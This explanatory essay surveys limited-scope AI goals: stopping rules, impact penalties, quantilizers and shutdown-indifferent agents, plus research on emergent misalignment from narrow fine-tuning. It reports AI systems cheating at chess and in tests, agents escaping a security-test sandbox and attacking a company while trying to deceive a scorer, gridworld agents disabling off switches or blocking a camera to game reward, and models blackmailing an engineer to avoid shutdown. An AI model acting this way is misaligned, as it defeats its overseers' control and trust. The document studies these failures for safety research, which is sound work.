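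The chess result also shows that an average is a poor guide to how a model will behave on a particular task. An Astra model has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test, yet Astra used the engine every time Hoang gave it the original instructions. The averages are also uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Still, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic do much better than some rivals on the same scenarios, so training a capable agent does not have to produce frequent cheating. Developers have good reason to reduce it. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously, an example of emergent misalignment.

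### Where exact goals work

Exact goals work well when a program can check everything that matters about the result. Machine-checked proofs, such as the Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, are the clearest case, because persuasive writing can't hide a gap from the checker. They mostly avoid the usual problems with exact goals. A valid proof is what the mathematician wanted, so the score leaves out little. The checker receives the whole proof at once, so it doesn't matter that a reward can't depend on earlier steps. The proof is also a file on a computer, so the goal doesn't have to identify anything in the physical world.

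People still have to state the theorem correctly. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A mathematician who forgets this can write a statement that looks right but means something else. A statement can also be true only because it covers no cases. No number is both greater than 10 and less than 5, so a system can prove almost any conclusion that begins "for every number greater than 10 and less than 5". The checker also needs a list of permitted assumptions, or a system could assume the theorem it was supposed to prove.

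Stating a theorem and its definitions correctly is a much smaller job than writing down human values. A mathematician can read the definitions and the statement without following millions of lines of proof, and other mathematicians can catch mistakes. A proof checker can't determine whether the theorem was worth proving or whether the proof helps anyone understand it.

Most software tests don't check everything that makes a result correct. A test for sorting a thousand names into alphabetical order can do so if it checks that the names are in order and that every original name is still there. Without the second check, a program that deletes all the names would pass. For a payroll system or a web browser, nobody can write down everything that a correct program must do, so a model that passes every test may still have failed at the task.

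An exact check can also fail when the result is only evidence of something else. In the hacking challenges, a program checks without error whether the submitted flag matches the right one. But the testers wanted to know whether the model could break into the system, and a flag copied from the internet doesn't show that. Copying doesn't cause this problem when the goal is to get a proof of a theorem, because a copied proof still proves it.

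Checking the result also doesn't reveal what a system did to get it. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A proof checker would still accept a correct proof from such agents, because the proof doesn't record which computers they broke into while looking for it.

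## Goals that are meant to stop

The agents that broke out of ExploitGym had a finite task, but this did not keep their behaviour within limits. A limited-scope goal specifies a result, but usually not how much effort the result is worth or how sure the system should be before it stops. Claim 3, that a goal with a stopping point is harder to install than one without, depends on how well designers can set those limits.

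### One million paperclips

Bostrom's AI, whose only goal is to make exactly one million paperclips, shows how a finite goal can lead to endless work. Suppose it assigns a utility of 1 to a world with exactly one million of its paperclips and 0 to any other. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Here that average is just the probability of success:

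expected utility = P(exactly one million paperclips)

After a first count, the AI is 99% sure it has succeeded. Suppose each further check finds and corrects 90% of the remaining errors.

| Further checks | Probability of success | Gain from the latest check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | – |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 3 | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |

The gains from checking again shrink quickly but never reach zero, so the AI continues. After a thousand recounts, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the cameras are faulty or the AI's own memories are false. To reduce that doubt, it could build better instruments and more computers, and it has no reason to leave any resources for people.

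Bostrom calls this infrastructure profusion. A smaller target does not prevent it, and *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, gives the same example with a goal of ten paperclips.

The argument applies to systems that choose among many possible plans by their probability of success. Choosing this way also makes a system useful when a machine jams or a delivery of wire goes missing. The argument does not apply to most software. For example, a program that bends a wire into a paperclip, adds one to a counter and halts at a million never estimates whether the paperclips exist, so it has no uncertainty to reduce.

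### Costs, discounts and deadlines

People stop counting because they have other things to do. A designer can imitate this by subtracting a penalty c for each check, so that the AI maximises P(success) − cn, where n is the number of checks. If c is 0.0005, the first two checks in the table are worth making and the third is not, so the AI stops after two. This solves the problem as Bostrom posed it.

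The solution works only if the penalty covers everything the AI might use. If the designer penalizes only electricity from the factory's own meter, the AI can take the neighbours' electricity without penalty. The penalty for each harmful plan also has to exceed the plan's benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance that thieves will take some of the paperclips, and the AI could remove that risk by taking control of the surrounding streets. It will do so unless the penalty for that plan is more than 0.01. The designer therefore has to set a penalty for each kind of harm, which is much of the work that a small, finite goal was supposed to avoid.

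Discounting, which makes later results count for less, is weaker. If each day's delay multiplies the value of success by 0.9, correcting an error ten days late is worth about 35% as much as correcting it immediately. The first check would still add about 0.003 to expected utility. Discounting shrinks later gains but keeps them positive, so an AI told to finish "as soon as possible" would make the paperclips quickly and then start checking.

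A deadline works better. If the goal is to have a million paperclips by six o'clock today, nothing the AI does at seven can change whether it succeeded. It might still assign some probability to its clock being fast, but even a small penalty for acting would outweigh that possibility. However, a deadline does not limit what the AI does before six, and a very capable system could do a lot in that time.

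A target that repeats, such as a million paperclips every year, gives the AI a reason not to seize the world's computers to recount this year's paperclips. Doing so could provoke people into shutting it down, which would ruin next year's production. After many recounts, the risk of shutdown is much larger than the risk of a counting error. But people become less able to shut the AI down as it becomes more powerful, and the repeating goal gives it a permanent reason to avoid being switched off.

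A designer could also make the AI optimise less hard, for example by having it treat any probability of 0.999 or more as certainty. The AI would then stop after one further check. This rule determines when the AI stops, but not how it reaches 0.999. Arbital adds that the limit has to hold at every level of a system's internal organisation. An AI with a finite order to fill might set itself the subgoal of finding the cheapest possible wire, and keep searching indefinitely. More resources and better thinking help with almost any subgoal, so the incentive to acquire them would arise in many places, and designers would have to counter it in each.

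### Accepting a good enough result

A satisficer accepts any action that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Its rule is to choose some action a for which

E[U(a)] ≥ t

where E[U(a)] is the expected utility of the action and t is a threshold set by the designer.

A threshold can remove the motive to cheat, and it works best when it is easy to reach honestly. A reader of *When to use quantilization* gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. If pay rises with every extra mark, all teachers gain by teaching to the test. If they instead get a single bonus when their students pass a certain mark, good teachers can earn it by teaching well, and only bad teachers need to drill their students on the questions.

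The rule still permits extreme actions. With a threshold of 0.99, counting the paperclips once is acceptable, but so is turning a continent into counting machines, because that plan also scores at least 0.99. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) raises the possibility of a satisficer building a maximiser, since handing the job to a maximiser is one way to get a good enough result. The designer would need another rule for choosing among acceptable actions.

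In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that a wide range of decision rules, including satisficing, share the tendency to seek power that people usually associate with maximisers. They illustrate this with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man that has three possible endings. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, and we can compare three ways of choosing across all six.

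| Rule for choosing an ending | Chance of survival in the six cases | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 100% in four, 0% in two | 67% |
| Pick at random among those worth at least 5 | 100% in two, 50% in four | 67% |
| Pick at random among all three | 67% in all six | 67% |

All three rules favour survival, because two of the three endings require it. In the general theorem, if every setting of an agent's goals that leads it to favour one set of outcomes, A, has n rearrangements that lead it to favour another set, B, with no rearrangement counted twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. Turner and Tadepalli call an agent retargetable if its goals can be rearranged in this way. Staying active and keeping options open make more outcomes reachable, so most goals for a retargetable agent favour doing both.

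The agent also has to be capable enough to reach those outcomes. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player can reach far more final screens by leaving the first room, so leaving is better for most goals defined on the final screen. But DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of that room, whatever reward it is given. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable and therefore more inclined to seek power.

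"Seek power" is a strong phrase for a tendency that a random chooser shares. The theorem also counts all rearrangements of a goal equally, whereas developers choose goals deliberately and test the results. It shows that replacing "best" with "good enough" is not a general protection, but not that a satisficer with an order for paperclips would seize resources. The theorem does not apply to a rule that always takes the same action, but nobody can redirect a system that follows such a rule to a new job.

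### Penalising large effects

Another remedy is to penalize the agent for having a large effect on the world. Listing every bad side effect is impractical, so the designer needs a general measure. Attainable utility preservation measures how much the agent's ability to achieve other goals changes. Breaking a machine makes it harder to do anything that needs the machine, including whatever the designer really wanted, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals should avoid much of this damage.

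Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the modified reward for taking action a in situation s as

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the ordinary reward. Each of the N auxiliary goals can be random and unrelated to the task, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the total score the agent could get on goal i after taking action a. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

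Suppose a factory robot has to fetch a part, there are two auxiliary goals, and λ is 0.1.

| Action | Reward | Attainable on goal 1 | Attainable on goal 2 | Average change | Reward after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the short route and spill the paint | 1 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Take the long route | 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Take control of the other robots first | 1 | 30 | 26 | 20 | −1 |

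The robot takes the long route. It also leaves the other robots alone, because the formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. The penalty on gains is the one needed in the paperclip example. The AI might go on recounting, since a careful recount changes almost nothing, but the formula would penalise it heavily for taking over the world's computers to do so.

An earlier paper, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), tested the method on five small grid puzzles. An ordinary agent passed two of them, and an agent with the full method passed all five. In one puzzle, the agent would be switched off after two steps unless it disabled the switch. A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled the switch, because staying on was a gain in ability compared with being shut down.

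A version that looked only one step ahead failed because its penalty for disabling the off switch was too small. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on, and each later point counts for 0.996 of the one before. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249, so the penalty is only 1. The successful version compared the results nine steps ahead. By then, doing nothing would have led to shutdown, so the penalty was about 250.

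The designer also has to choose what to compare the agent's actions with. In another puzzle, the agent earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. One version of the method compared the current world with the one that would have existed if the agent had never acted. The agent saved the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which made the world match the comparison again. The full method avoids this by making the comparison, at each step, with what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

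The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a much larger game in which patterns of coloured cells grow and die. The agent earned reward for adding or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect its reward. They used a single auxiliary goal, which they had not designed for the task.

| Task | Side effects compared with an ordinary agent | Reward compared with an ordinary agent |
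|---|---|---|
| Add grey cells (easy version) | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Add grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Add grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These are good results for such a simple penalty, though they vary a lot between tasks. A crude penalty for any change to the board prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation in two of the tasks, but in the last one it left the agent wandering and usually earning nothing.

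The size of the penalty is hard to set. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when the penalty weight λ was too high. In most of the 2019 puzzles, reaching the goal earned 1 point but ended the game, and the agent was penalised by λ for losing the ability to pursue anything else. Finishing was therefore worth 1 − λ, so the agent never finished when λ was above 1. A designer can start with a high penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful, but nothing guarantees that the first useful behaviour will be harmless.

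The method also needs a safe way to do nothing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, discusses environments without one. Driving on a motorway is an obvious case, since letting go of the wheel has large effects. People also want some large effects, such as wiping out malaria. A penalty low enough to permit this might also permit equally large effects that nobody wanted.

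### Staying close to what people do

A quantilizer limits how far a system can depart from ordinary behaviour. The designer supplies a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action that, say, a competent person might take. The system ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the best fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the design in 2015 and proved a limit on the harm it can do. For any cost c that is never negative,

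E[c | quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[c | D]

A quantilizer chooses from the top fraction q of actions, which multiplies the probability of each of those actions by 1/q and reduces the probability of every other action to zero. In the worst case, all the harmful actions are in the top fraction, so the expected harm rises by a factor of 1/q. If an ordinary person would cause a particular disaster one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause it at most one time in ten thousand.

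For the paperclip order, D might describe what factory managers do when a batch is finished. Most count the batch once or twice and ship it. The top 1% might include managers who weigh every box, but almost none who would build a computer the size of a city. The designer does not have to foresee what form a disaster would take, provided that people rarely cause it.

*When to use quantilization* explains why simpler compromises lack this guarantee. If a designer adds a bonus for actions that people often take and has the system maximise the total, the system will usually settle on one action. If that action has a hidden flaw, the system makes the same mistake every time. A quantilizer instead spreads its choices over many actions. Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected score under the same limit on how far the system raises the probability of any action.

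The guarantee assumes that the effects missing from the score can only be harmful. If people's actions also bring large hidden benefits, the top 1% might exclude these benefits while keeping the harms. When hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation (q = 1) is safe, according to the essay. If hidden harm has a known limit, maximising may be better.

Repeated use weakens the bound. A system that runs a one-in-ten-thousand risk 1,000 times has almost a 10% chance of disaster. Choosing the steps of a plan separately weakens the bound further, because the increases in risk multiply. If a disaster takes three unusual steps in a row, choosing each from the top 1% could make each step 100 times as likely, and the disaster a million times as likely. The designer can avoid this by having the system choose whole plans at once, but then needs a base distribution over whole plans.

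The choice of q also limits how good the results can be. With q = 0.01, the system performs about as well as a person on their best day in a hundred. That is enough to run a paperclip factory well, but may not be enough to find a cure that no human researcher would find in a million attempts. Lowering q gives better results but a weaker bound.

### Rewarding one step at a time

A system that cares only about the immediate result of each action has no reason to gather resources for later. But most useful work requires steps that pay off only later. *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that gets the foresight from an overseer instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the total of all later rewards. The MONA method adjusts it to increase only

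rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer has to judge the step without waiting to see how much reward it eventually brings. Otherwise the long-term incentive would return.

In one of the paper's experiments, an agent in a grid was supposed to push a single box into a hole. A camera monitored the hole, and the episode ended when it detected a box going in, but the reward counted every box. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in others. With MONA, blocking the camera brought neither immediate reward nor approval, and the agent pushed in one box as intended.

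Another experiment had a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA removed this incentive, because the later reward for passing no longer affected how the model learned to write the tests.

These experiments support using the method against cheating that takes several steps. A model can still cheat within one step, such as by writing a test that merely looks thorough to the overseer. *MONA* presents this as a worthwhile tradeoff, because an overseer can deal with a single bad step more easily than with a long scheme in which every step looks innocent. However, the system learns only the plans whose value the overseer can recognise. On a finite task, it also stops only if the overseer recognises that the thousandth recount is pointless.

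### Making shutdown irrelevant

People can also end a task by switching the system off, if it does not resist. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent prefers making 100 paperclips before a noon shutdown to making 50. But it has no preference between a future that ends at noon and one that ends in the evening, however many paperclips it makes in each.

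Under some further conditions, an agent like this ignores how its actions change the probability of each length. One way to write its score for an action a is

V(a) = Σ w(ℓ) × E[U | a, length ℓ]

where the weights w(ℓ) stay the same whatever the agent does. An ordinary maximiser uses the real probability of each length given a. Suppose an AI will make 10 paperclips if people shut it down at noon and 100 if they leave it on until evening. Blocking the off switch would take enough time to cost it two paperclips in either case, and would raise the chance of running until evening from 50% to 99%.

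| Action | Shutdown at noon | Shutdown in the evening | Ordinary maximiser's score | Thornley's agent, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 100 | 55 | 55 |
| Block the switch | 8 | 98 | 97.1 | 53 |

The ordinary maximiser blocks the switch, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone because blocking it means fewer paperclips however long the agent runs. To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues gave them the same small task repeatedly and reduced the reward each time an agent chose a run length it had already chosen. In simple gridworlds, the agents learned to vary the run length at random while still collecting most of the reward available at each length.

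The design relies on the agent losing something if it resists being switched off. If the agent could block the switch without losing anything, it would be indifferent about whether to do so. The design also does not limit what the agent does while it is on. An AI that maximises paperclips until noon can still do a great deal of harm before then. The proposal therefore lets people stop an open-ended system but gives the system no reason to stop on its own.

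### Whether language models keep to a target

Language models do not calculate expected utilities in any obvious way, so they might avoid these problems. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with goals modelled on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar within a healthy range. With such goals, too much is as bad as too little, so a model that understands them has no reason to maximise anything.

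Two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each did four kinds of task, with ten runs per task and 100 steps per run. At every step, the model received the current numbers, its past actions and its rewards, and replied with how much to consume or harvest. The rewards were correct, so a model could not gain by cheating.

Both models mostly succeeded at keeping one quantity near a target of 100, but when they had two independent quantities to manage, both often pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then started consuming too much of the second, which finished 227 above its target. In another, it increased its consumption by 5 at a time until it was taking 325 in a single step, and finished 10,978 above target.

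Another task had no upper target, but each extra unit of a good was worth less than the one before, so the best policy was to divide the harvest evenly. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, then put all 10 units a step into the first good from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. Telling the models to balance the two goods helped, but some runs still failed. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong.

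Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain, because reinforcement learning usually rewards more of everything. They also suggest that a model may start to copy the pattern of its own recent answers instead of following its instructions. Copying better explains the run that rose in steps of 5, since 15, 20, 25, 30 is an easy sequence for a text predictor to continue. It would also explain the runs that got stuck repeating 2, 3, 4. If the models were copying, they were not pursuing an open-ended goal, but the problem for anyone relying on them to manage a food supply would have been much the same.

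The experiments show that such failures happen, but the paper gives no overall failure rates. Its tables show runs that the researchers chose because they had gone wrong. Both models are also small and date from 2024, so newer ones may do much better.

*SimulCost* (2026) examines stopping in a more practical task, in which language models chose settings for physics simulations, such as how fine a grid to use. Their instructions said that every attempt added to the cost. Experts who read the models' reasoning found that some reached an accurate enough answer early but kept looking for the best one, and others chose far finer settings than the job needed. Some made the opposite mistake, stopping as soon as one test passed and missing cheaper solutions. These models seem to have been bad at judging when to stop, and one would not expect agents determined to remove every doubt to stop too early.

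### The case for restraint

Some writers on AI risk think limiting the scope of a system's goals should take priority over getting its values exactly right. They want developers to avoid scope-sensitive goals, which are open-ended goals that rate a result as better the more of the world it covers. They argue that mistakes in a goal matter less when the goal is small. If a health minister's system neglects clinics while delivering bed nets to one district by June, the district suffers only until then. But if the system is trying to minimise malaria deaths everywhere and for ever, the harm spreads as far as the system's power, and the system has a reason to resist correction.

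The argument applies even to systems that do exactly what their owners want. A scope-sensitive system that served one company or government could give it lasting control over everyone else. If powerful systems have only limited goals, a single set of values is less likely to take over, and people can keep changing their minds about what they want. The designers' work is also easier in one respect, because they do not have to decide what humanity should want in the long run.

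Restrained systems will be less useful, though the loss is small for much everyday work. Someone who wants a bug fixed or a trip booked does not need a system that never stops. The loss is larger in running a company, fighting a war or doing research, where an extra advantage is nearly always worth having. A company that accepts limits on such work may lose to a rival that does not. Restraint may therefore delay the most serious dangers without removing them, but the delay would be valuable if researchers used it to make alignment more reliable.

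It is also difficult to say which goals count as restrained. One system could have the task of writing a detailed plan to maximise a company's profit, and another the task of carrying out whatever plan is in the file where that plan is saved. Each task is finite, but together the two systems pursue profit without limit. A rule applied to one task at a time would allow both. Similarly, Drexler's separate services could add up to an open-ended system if something kept commissioning new jobs.

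Restrained systems would also have to coexist with any unrestrained ones that careless or ambitious developers build. Supporters of restraint hope that many limited systems could together stop an unrestrained one from taking over, which might work if there were enough of them and they started early. But watching for dangerous systems never ends, so people would have to keep assigning the work in limited pieces or give at least one system an open-ended goal.

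## Training on narrow cases, rules or general principles

Proposals for restrained systems assume that a developer can give a system a limited goal without changing anything else about it. With language models, developers usually try to do this by fine-tuning on examples, which cover only a tiny part of the situations the model will meet in use. Its behaviour in other situations depends on how it generalises from those examples. Training on a few thousand examples of one bad habit can make a model behave badly in general, while training on thousands of examples of good behaviour in one kind of situation can leave its behaviour elsewhere almost unchanged.

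### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, discovered by accident that bad behavior learned from narrow training can spread to other situations. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they collected 6,000 programming requests, such as for a function that copies a file, and paired each with code containing a security flaw. Nothing in the data indicated that the code was insecure. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on these examples.

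The models learned to write insecure code, but they also praised Nazis, recommended fraud and wrote that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less of it, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked it for code.

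The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes several comparisons that help explain why training on insecure code caused misalignment. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the users in the examples had asked for it for educational purposes. Since the assistant's answers were identical in that version, the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The misalignment seems to depend on giving flawed code to someone who doesn't expect it. The number of different examples also mattered, since models trained on only 500 showed little misalignment.

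Betley and colleagues compared the models trained on insecure code with "jailbroken" models, which had been fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. The models trained on insecure code refused harmful requests much more often than the jailbroken ones but gave more malicious answers to innocent questions, so a loss of refusals can't simply explain their behavior.

Other groups then found stronger versions of the effect. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports, and got malicious answers about 40% of the time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that reinforcement learning can also cause the effect.

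The OpenAI team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, or personas, during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on harmful answers strengthens a malicious one. A model can fit the insecure code examples by learning to put flaws in code, or by becoming more like a character who harms people. The loss is the same either way, because the examples contain only code. The same ambiguity led the CoinRun agent to run past its coin. Anna Soligo and colleagues found that training reaches the second, more general solution more easily. That solution lowers the loss as much with a smaller change to the weights, and small disturbances to the weights damage it less.

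If a narrow solution exists but is harder to reach, training the model differently might find it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, using 29 learning schedules, which set how much the weights change at each stage of training. They looked for a run that had learned the advice at least as well as another run but behaved better in general.

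With 24 test questions, some runs seemed to succeed, with alignment scores 16 or 17 points higher on a 100-point scale. With more than 200 questions, the largest difference was only 2 to 5 points, so most of the apparent success was noise. In most of the other models and datasets Zhang and colleagues examined, a model that had learned its narrow bad advice better also behaved worse in general.

This is good evidence that developers can't get a narrow result just by adjusting the schedule, at least for that model and dataset. But Soligo and colleagues did get one by penalising changes to the model's behaviour on other subjects. This works because the penalty adds some information about where the new behaviour should stop.

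Forgetting may also cause part of the damage. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website, using the highest-rated answer to each question in one dataset and the lowest-rated in another. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-rated ones caused some. Good chemistry answers presumably don't teach malice, so the extra training may have partly erased the models' earlier safety training.

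### Where the misbehaviour spreads

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model trained on bad advice about one subject, such as medicine, becomes unreliable mainly about that subject. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers for one combination of subject (medicine, finance or sports) and task (giving advice, tutoring, critique or summarising), then tested them on all twelve combinations.

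The misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. This is partly because an open question about an investment leaves room for harmful advice, while a summary of a mathematics passage is hard to make harmful without making it nonsense. The researchers also trained a small model on an artificial language, where they could control how well it learned each task. Misalignment spread further from the tasks it had learned well.

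These results make a narrow target harder to define, because the boundary a developer intends may not match the one a model learns. A company that labelled its fine-tuning data "medical" and tested the model only on medical questions would miss much of the damage.

### How much depends on the test

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the findings are. They fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the misaligned model recovered after about 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice, as if the safe examples had protected it.

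The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and a second round of training on risky advice could misalign the model again. Emergent misalignment still occurred, so the result mostly undermines claims that it is easy to reverse. However, Askin and colleagues found that training on good answers to almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero, so it remains unclear how durable such reversals are.

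Length also affects test results. A common defence is interleaving, or mixing ordinary examples with good answers into the harmful training data, but researchers have disagreed about whether it works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* traces much of the disagreement to the shortness of the standard test questions. Longer questions substantially changed the measured misalignment in models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. A developer who tests only short questions could therefore misjudge how well interleaving has worked.

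Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that interleaving can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. The team then added an instruction to format each answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the training data. With this instruction, the model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

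The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues also revisited the educational version of the insecure code data, which had seemed harmless in the original study. GPT-4.1 trained on it became misaligned when the test questions mentioned educational purposes. A related defence, inoculation prompting, adds a statement to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as "cheating is allowed". This prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but similar statements could bring it back, even if they had the opposite meaning.

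In one sense, a model like this has stayed narrower, because it misbehaves only in certain contexts. But those are not the contexts the developer chose. For example, the model can give a poisonous recipe to someone who only mentioned a fishing trip.

### Teaching a model where a behaviour stops

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains this pattern as a spurious correlation. Suppose someone describes a security problem in every harmful training example, and every good example is about something else. The model can then learn to give a harmful answer whenever a security problem is mentioned, whatever the person asks. Adding more good examples about other things doesn't correct this, because none of them combines a security problem with a good answer.

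Their remedy is to create that combination automatically. A training example might begin "I store my customers' passwords myself", followed by a request for security advice and a bad answer. Their program copies the opening sentence onto an unrelated example, such as a request for an egg recipe with a good answer. The recipe answer stays the same, and nobody has to write new text or identify which examples are harmful.

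The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad advice and added good examples equal to 20% of the harmful data. In most versions, half of the good examples were copies of the other half, and the researchers varied what they added to the copies. They then asked the model general questions, preceded by a sentence related to the subject of the harmful data, and measured the share of coherent answers that were misaligned.

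| Good examples mixed in | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples, no copies | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Copies with nothing added | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Copies with a sentence from everyday chats | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Copies with a sentence from the fine-tuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

The models kept the narrow behaviour. With the full method, 93% to 99% of their answers were still misaligned when users asked for advice on the subject of the harmful training. In this case, a narrow target stayed fairly narrow once the data included examples of where it didn't apply. Even sentences from everyday chats produced most of this effect, so the developer did not need a complete list of exceptions.

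Mai and Kaczér tested only one fairly small model. Their method covers only contexts that appear in the training data, and it had no effect on general questions asked without a related sentence. On those questions, 6.0% of the medical model's answers were misaligned, compared with 5.6% with ordinary examples. Still, the result is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that the effects of narrow training can't be kept narrow.

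### Good training that does not spread

Developers who want good behaviour have the opposite problem. Anthropic encountered it after finding that Claude and other companies' models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model working as an email agent learned that the engineer about to shut it down was having an affair. Some models used the affair to blackmail the engineer.

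In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on similar dilemmas. They generated thousands of them, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong, and fine-tuned on those. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new answers to the same kind of dilemma, adding an instruction to think carefully about ethics and established rules. They removed the instruction before training the model on these answers, which were more likely to discuss why an action would be wrong. They also tried a quite different setup, in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

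| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data produced the same improvement as the largest set of similar dilemmas, using about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of many other situations. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations very different from those dilemmas it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

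Training directly on a test can therefore be worse than useless as a safety measure, because developers can no longer rely on the score to detect a problem that remains. Kutasov and colleagues still think this training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one jailbreak. Blackmail in a story, however, was a symptom of a broader fault.

The quality of the answers explains some of the difference. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training, so asking for advice instead of action was not enough. The experiments also don't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving better answers.

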